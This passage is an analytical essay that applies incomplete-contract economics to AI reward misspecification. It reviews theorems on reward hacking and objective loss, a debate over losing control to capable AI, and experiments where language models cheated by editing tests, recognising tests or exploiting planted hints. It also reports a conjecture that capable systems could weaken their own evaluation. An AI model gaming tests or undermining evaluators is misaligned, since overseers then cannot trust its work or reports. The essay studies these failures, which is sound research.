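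If a court can't observe the values or costs, the contract has to give the parties a reason to report them honestly. Hart describes how this could work at the coal mine. Suppose the manager's pay rises with the cost she reports, and she claims a cost of 60 when her true cost is 40. The power plant can challenge her and say that the cost is 40. She then pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer to supply coal at 50. If she accepts, she has shown that she lied, because she would lose money at a cost of 60, and the plant collects the fine. If she refuses, the challenge fails and the plant also pays a fine. The manager can foresee this, so she reports 40.

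The result requires that the parties can attach probabilities to their future gains and losses, and that both learn the relevant facts before they settle the details. They must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, or be at least slightly averse to risk and able to pay large penalties. And the best contract must not depend on details that affect neither side's preferences once those details are known. Maskin (2002) stresses in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that even then, the parties may fall short of a complete contract because a court still can't verify some facts.

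Hart and Moore (1999) replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. Their argument relies on renegotiation. When a fine is about to go to an outsider, the two parties would rather renegotiate and share the money, so the threat of the fine fails. Maskin answers that a gamble can replace the fine. The loser of a challenge pays or receives a large sum with equal probability, which deters anyone who dislikes risk but gives the other party nothing on average. Hart and Moore's model therefore needs both parties to be indifferent to risk, as well as free to renegotiate and unable to use third parties.

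Hart later called these assumptions strong and admitted he wasn't comfortable with them. But 18 years after Maskin and Tirole published their mechanism, he knew of no real contract that used it, and he concluded that people are not fully rational. Maskin had already conceded that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their future payoffs, and suggested that bounded rationality (the limits on how well people can foresee and reason) might explain why contracts are incomplete.

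An AI designer meets some of Maskin and Tirole's conditions easily. A penalty in a reward function is a number, so the designer can make it as large as necessary, and there is no money for anyone to share. The designer of the box robot might also not need to foresee vases if the robot stopped and asked about anything unfamiliar. But the robot would have to notice that the vase mattered, and a person who understood the situation as well as the robot did would have to be there to answer. Those conditions are easier to meet for a robot in a warehouse than for a system that works alone for days on something its designer doesn't fully understand.

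The condition about irrelevant details is the hardest to meet. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose product is blue if he tried hard and red otherwise. Nobody cares about the colour, so the parties would have no reason to report it honestly afterwards. The contract can therefore reward effort by colour only if someone thought of colour beforehand. Maskin and Tirole say that the standard principal-agent model breaks their condition in this way, and that its performance measures must be describable in advance. Most reward functions for AI are built on such measures. The theorem therefore weakens the argument that misspecification is unavoidable, but mainly where a person can still decide what to do after the surprise has occurred.

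### Written principles and unwritten norms

The box robot's designer wrote its reward by hand. Developers of large language models often estimate the reward from people's choices instead, as Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward r to each answer so that

probability of preferring answer 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₀))

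If answer 1 has a reward one unit higher than answer 2, the formula predicts that people will choose it about 73 percent of the time. Nobody has to list the contingencies, but people can judge only a limited number of answers, and the reward may be wrong for cases unlike those they saw. Stanczak and colleagues therefore treat the resulting reward as an incomplete contract. They stretch the analogy when they describe a model as implicitly accepting or rejecting the contract, because a model that fails to learn a behaviour hasn't turned down an offer.

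They propose filling the gaps using social norms, economic theory and contract law, and they see vague objectives as an opportunity to give more people a say. For example, a model that suggests a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden has missed a norm that a local would know. They deliberately leave out the technical details, so their paper shows where designers might look for implied terms but doesn't test whether a model would follow them.

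Hadfield and Koh ask when an AI agent that shops or negotiates for someone should fill a gap in its instructions itself and when it should check with that person. They also return to external penalties, which seemed hard to apply to machines in 2018. The law could require every agent to be registered to a person who is responsible for what it does, or it could let agents own assets that a court can seize. Either way, the person or the agent could be penalized if the agent broke an implied term.

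A gap between what AI shoppers choose and what people want may not always be harmful. If AI shoppers' mistakes are independent and average out to zero in a large market, prices still reflect what people want, although individual buyers get somewhat worse goods. In a 2024 model by Dai and Koh, distorted choices by AI shoppers can push prices down far enough to leave consumers better off overall. But if many AI shoppers share the same bias, prices can stop reflecting what people want.

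AI companies have tried to fill gaps with written principles. In constitutional AI, a developer supplies a list of principles and trains the model to choose answers that it predicts will fit them better. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five broad values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI justified the change in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, by saying that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

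Even a broad written principle is an express term. Stanczak and colleagues point out that a rule against "harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harmful and what counts as bias, so the rule has gaps too. An instruction to use judgment is also an express term, but it works like a clause that requires a builder to take reasonable care. The clause holds the builder to standards outside the contract instead of listing what careful builders do, and a court can decide whether the work met those standards.

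A language model has to get those standards from what it learned about people in training, including from the huge amount of human writing that shows what people object to. So the instruction can bring in implied terms only if the model has learned the relevant norms and training has made it act on them. There is also no independent court. The company that wrote the principles usually decides what they meant and trains the model accordingly, whereas the worker in the room with the vase could expect someone other than her employer to settle a dispute.

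## Does the argument hold for highly capable AI?

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated reward while failing the true objective. Many AI researchers call it reward hacking. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it follows from the structure of training and that no amount of engineering will remove it. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, and their argument has four premises:

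- The true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation rewards.
- Training makes the system's behaviour follow the evaluation.
- The dimensions compete for limited resources, such as computing time.
- The system does not give full weight to what goes unrewarded.

If all four premises hold, some distortion is certain. But the premises don't determine how much harm it does, or whether it gets worse as systems become more capable.

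### The proof and an example

In Wang and Huang's model, the principal gives each dimension of quality a weight, wᵢ. The system divides a fixed budget of effort between the dimensions, and each extra unit of effort on a dimension improves it by less than the last. The evaluation rewards only some dimensions, with weights rᵢ. The system behaves as if it were maximising total quality with these weights:

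- rewarded dimensions: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- unrewarded dimensions: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the system's motivation that comes from the reward. The rest comes from the principal's values, which the system absorbed in training.

Under their Proposition 1, unrewarded dimensions get less effort than in the first best, and the principal ends up with less value. At the division of effort that is best for the principal, the last unit of effort is worth the same to the principal on every dimension, so the principal gains nothing from moving it. But the system discounts unrewarded dimensions more heavily than rewarded ones, so it gains by moving effort from the former to the latter until diminishing returns cancel the advantage.

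Suppose there are three equally valued dimensions, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation rewards two of them with a weight of 1, and λ is one half.

| Budget | Effort on each rewarded dimension | Effort on the unrewarded dimension | Value | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.89 | 3 |
| 12 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 5.77 | 6 |

Quadrupling the budget doubles the loss, from 0.11 to 0.23, but it also doubles the value, so the principal loses just under 4 percent either way. Although distortion is certain in this example, the principal is much better off with the more capable system.

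### How secure the premises are

Wang and Huang support the premise about missing dimensions by saying that a finite evaluation can't represent everything that matters. One objection is that a single model could judge a system's work as a whole. They reply that such a judge still produces only one number, so it controls only one dimension.

This reply fails because one number can depend on many things. In the example, a system that maximised a single score equal to the sum of all three qualities would spend one unit of effort on each dimension, which is the first best. Developers can learn little from a single score about what went wrong, but the main difficulty is building a judge that responds correctly to everything people value, including things nobody has thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification fundamental for this reason, which supports the premise better than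 counting a judge's outputs does. The premise can be false for narrow work. If the principal only wants to know whether a theorem is true, a computer-checked proof leaves out nothing that matters.

Behaviour almost certainly follows the evaluation at least somewhat, since otherwise training would be useless. Wang and Huang only need the system's behaviour to fit their weights, whether or not it pursues the reward consciously. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without an evaluation.

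The assumption that tasks compete for resources is less secure. Computing time is always finite, but the same work can serve several purposes, as when better reading helped Indian pupils in science. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the distortion. They also assume that more effort always improves every dimension. If effort beyond 4 units added nothing in the example, a system with a budget of 12 would spend 4 on each dimension and the distortion would disappear. Some real tasks have such a limit, because a program that already does exactly what its user wants can't become more correct.

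The loss depends heavily on how much weight the system gives to unrewarded work. In the three-dimension example, raising λ from one half to 0.99 increases the loss from 4 percent to 18 percent. With λ at zero the loss vanishes, so the model oddly implies that the system would divide its effort perfectly if nobody rewarded it. Wang and Huang take the system's ability as given, whereas developers use rewards partly to create that ability.

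### More tools and a possible threshold

Wang and Huang also argue that distortion grows "without bound" as developers give a system more tools. Any two tools can interact, so 10 tools make 45 pairs and 100 tools make 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs creates new ways to do a job well or badly, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality that the evaluation covers falls towards zero.

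The argument doesn't show that lower coverage leads to greater distortion. The paper cites Proposition 1 for this, but that proposition compares a system with the first best, not one level of coverage with another. Suppose there are 100 dimensions and everything else is as in the example. The principal loses 5.7 percent of the possible value if the evaluation rewards 33 dimensions, but only 0.5 percent if it rewards one, because the system then puts too much into that dimension and divides the rest evenly among the others, as the principal would. With λ at 0.99, the same change in coverage raises the loss from 41 percent to 80 percent. So falling coverage is dangerous mainly when the system gives very little weight to unrewarded work.

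Wang and Huang also suggest that, above some threshold of ability, a system benefits from weakening the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work too complicated for the evaluator to assess. Extra effort on the work brings diminishing returns, while the gain from a weaker evaluation grows with ability. Beyond the threshold, a more capable system could leave the principal worse off. They call this a conjecture because they haven't proved that the net gain from weakening the evaluation behaves as the argument requires. They also assume that evaluation never improves as the system becomes more capable, which rules out using capable systems as evaluators.

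### When the system can use up what people already have

In Wang and Huang's model, a neglected dimension gets little effort, but its quality can't fall below zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a robot that can also use up good things that already exist. People value several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

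Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute its objective leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the robot could use up a little more of it to improve its score. Their example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero and the objective mentions only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

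That loss is limited because the attributes can't go below zero. Their second theorem covers cases where an unmentioned attribute can fall much further. It says that the final outcome can be worse than any level one cares to name, provided that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility must form a compact set, for every level of utility.)

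For example, suppose the robot's objective includes x but not y, x + y can be at most 0, and people's utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. Each extra unit of x adds less utility than the last, while each further unit of y lost subtracts more. Utility is −2 when x and y are both zero, about −20 when x is 3 and y is −3, and about −403 when x is 6 and y is −6, even though the robot's score rises at each step.

In this model, a system that can optimise further does more damage, which supports the claim about ability. But the model assumes that the objective never changes and that nothing stops the robot from trading away what people left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the result reverses if either condition changes. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, all its gains on a suitable objective are real, though it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

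People can also revise the objective over time. If the robot might destroy one thing for almost no gain in another, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. If it never makes such wasteful trades, people can name the attributes they currently care about most and update the list as their priorities change. Each small step then improves the outcome, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from intervening. Both conditions would be harder to guarantee with a more capable system.

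### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective would need. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system brings them about. An untrained robot would probably fall over and do little harm, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective might rearrange the world in ways nobody wanted. Marklund et al. set a safety threshold, v, between the values of these two results and call anything below it catastrophic.

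Their main theorem says that for a fully informed system to reach the threshold, its objective must contain at least this much information about what people want:

(1/p) × [v log(v/v₀) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − v₀))]

Here v₀ is roughly the value of pursuing a random objective, with an allowance for its variability. With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits. Each outcome has some chance of being achievable by a capable system, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these chances. A small p raises the requirement because the designer doesn't know which safe outcomes will be possible and must identify many of them.

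Marklund and colleagues think the requirement would be prohibitive. They imagine that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. But if v is 0.5, v₀ is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. With v at 0.5, the part in square brackets reaches a terabyte only if v₀ is below 1/2^(16 trillion). They don't estimate v₀ or p for a real system, so the theorem doesn't show that specifying a safe objective is infeasible.

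The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the system generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. A system that had learned broad human norms could presumably generalise better. Both versions fix the objective before the system learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that continually revising the objective would help, but they leave open what happens when training stops before deployment, as it often does.

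They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want allows some objective to improve on the starting point, if the designer limits how hard the system optimises it. Greater ability can therefore be harmful past a certain point without being harmful from the start.

### What economists have found about abler agents

The economist Robin Hanson thinks existing research gives little reason to expect this reversal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which machines get ever better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, until people lose control over where society is going. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson replied that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but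 have not found that being smarter is one of them, other things being equal.

Hanson points out that the standard models already assume perfectly rational agents yet usually predict modest losses. He expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, as they do in the three-dimension example. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off choosing more capable advisers.

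Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, replied with examples of real child monarchs, such as Edward V of England, whose protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Armstrong argued that economic models predict modest losses because they assume that institutions enforce contracts and punish betrayal, whereas people can't count on institutions to restrain powerful AI. His examples show that agents can ruin a principal, but not that more capable advisers do so more often. Advisers have also deposed many adult rulers.

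Carlier and Davidson reviewed the economic research, consulted economists and concluded that the research offers little evidence either way. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Many people who worry about AI fear that it will do something its designers never considered, which these models rule out by assumption. After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They doubted that adding unforeseen actions to the models would help, because the results would follow almost directly from the actions the modeller chose to add.

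Hanson replied that real employers are often unaware of what their agents could do. He argued that economists would have had good reason to add this unawareness to their models if models without it had failed to explain a large part of real agency problems. He also said that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow easily, as with supply and demand. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is different has to show that what people overlook about AI differs in kind or scale from what employers overlook about their agents.

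Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce disaster in these models. But even an agent who reasons perfectly about two kinds of effort can choose only between those two. Much of an AI system's capability lies in finding options its designers missed, and models with a fixed list of actions can't show what happens as that list grows.

### Experiments on AI systems

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave language models programming tasks with tests that contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. When the researchers changed one expected answer in each task, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the realistic software tasks and 2.9 percent of the shorter programming puzzles.

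Several changes reduced cheating. In a version of the puzzles with openly contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests cut its cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. On contradictory software tasks, giving it a way to hand the problem to a human cut the rate from 54 percent to 9 percent, though this helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

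More capable models generally cheated more in these experiments, but the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similarly mixed pattern in *CheatBench*. They gave nine recent AI agents tasks such as using visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, and left hints about where to find the answer. Average scores across ten categories ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, three newer models found more of the hints than two older ones and were more likely to exploit the hints they found.

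That fits the view that more capable systems find more ways to cheat. But the average cheating rate on nine of the categories fell from 49 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 11 percent for its successor, Opus 5.5. Developers can evidently reduce cheating while improving a model, although Opus 5.5 still cheated on 62 percent of the mathematical research tasks.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while the five other models cheated in 65 to 100 percent of theirs. Ozer and Nti then added a single sentence telling all seven models that the specification took priority and that they should leave the bad test failing and explain why. With that instruction, none of the models cheated in 280 attempts.

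The original instructions were an incomplete contract. They required code that followed the specification and made passing every test the condition for acceptance, but didn't specify which mattered more. The Claude models filled the gap as a conscientious employee might. The added sentence worked for the other models because Ozer and Nti already knew what the conflict would be, so it doesn't show how to handle a conflict nobody has foreseen.

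Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models do useful work that doesn't increase their own reward. In the July 2026 experiment, a model could take a sure reward of 0.35 or give up an amount of reward, k, to check for a danger facing its partner. The partner followed a script, so the team succeeded only if the model checked. Checking earned the model more than the sure reward only if its share of the team's reward was above 0.35 + k. If k was 0.10, for example, its share had to be more than 0.45.

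Each of five models made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the economic prediction closely, never checking just below the predicted share and always checking just above it. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9 percent of the decisions where checking reduced its reward, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 percent. All five models almost always understood which choice had the higher payoff, so the difference was in how they acted on the payoffs. However, the payoffs were only described in a prompt and were not used as training rewards. Fable's willingness to check also depended on the setting. In a version without scripted partners, it checked in 56 percent of cases when checking was free and in none at a price of 0.40.

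Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22 percent to 100 percent, while checking fell from 51 percent to 0.3 percent. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the standard game, where the option that looked most valuable was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent, and when the least valuable option was the dangerous one, success fell to zero.
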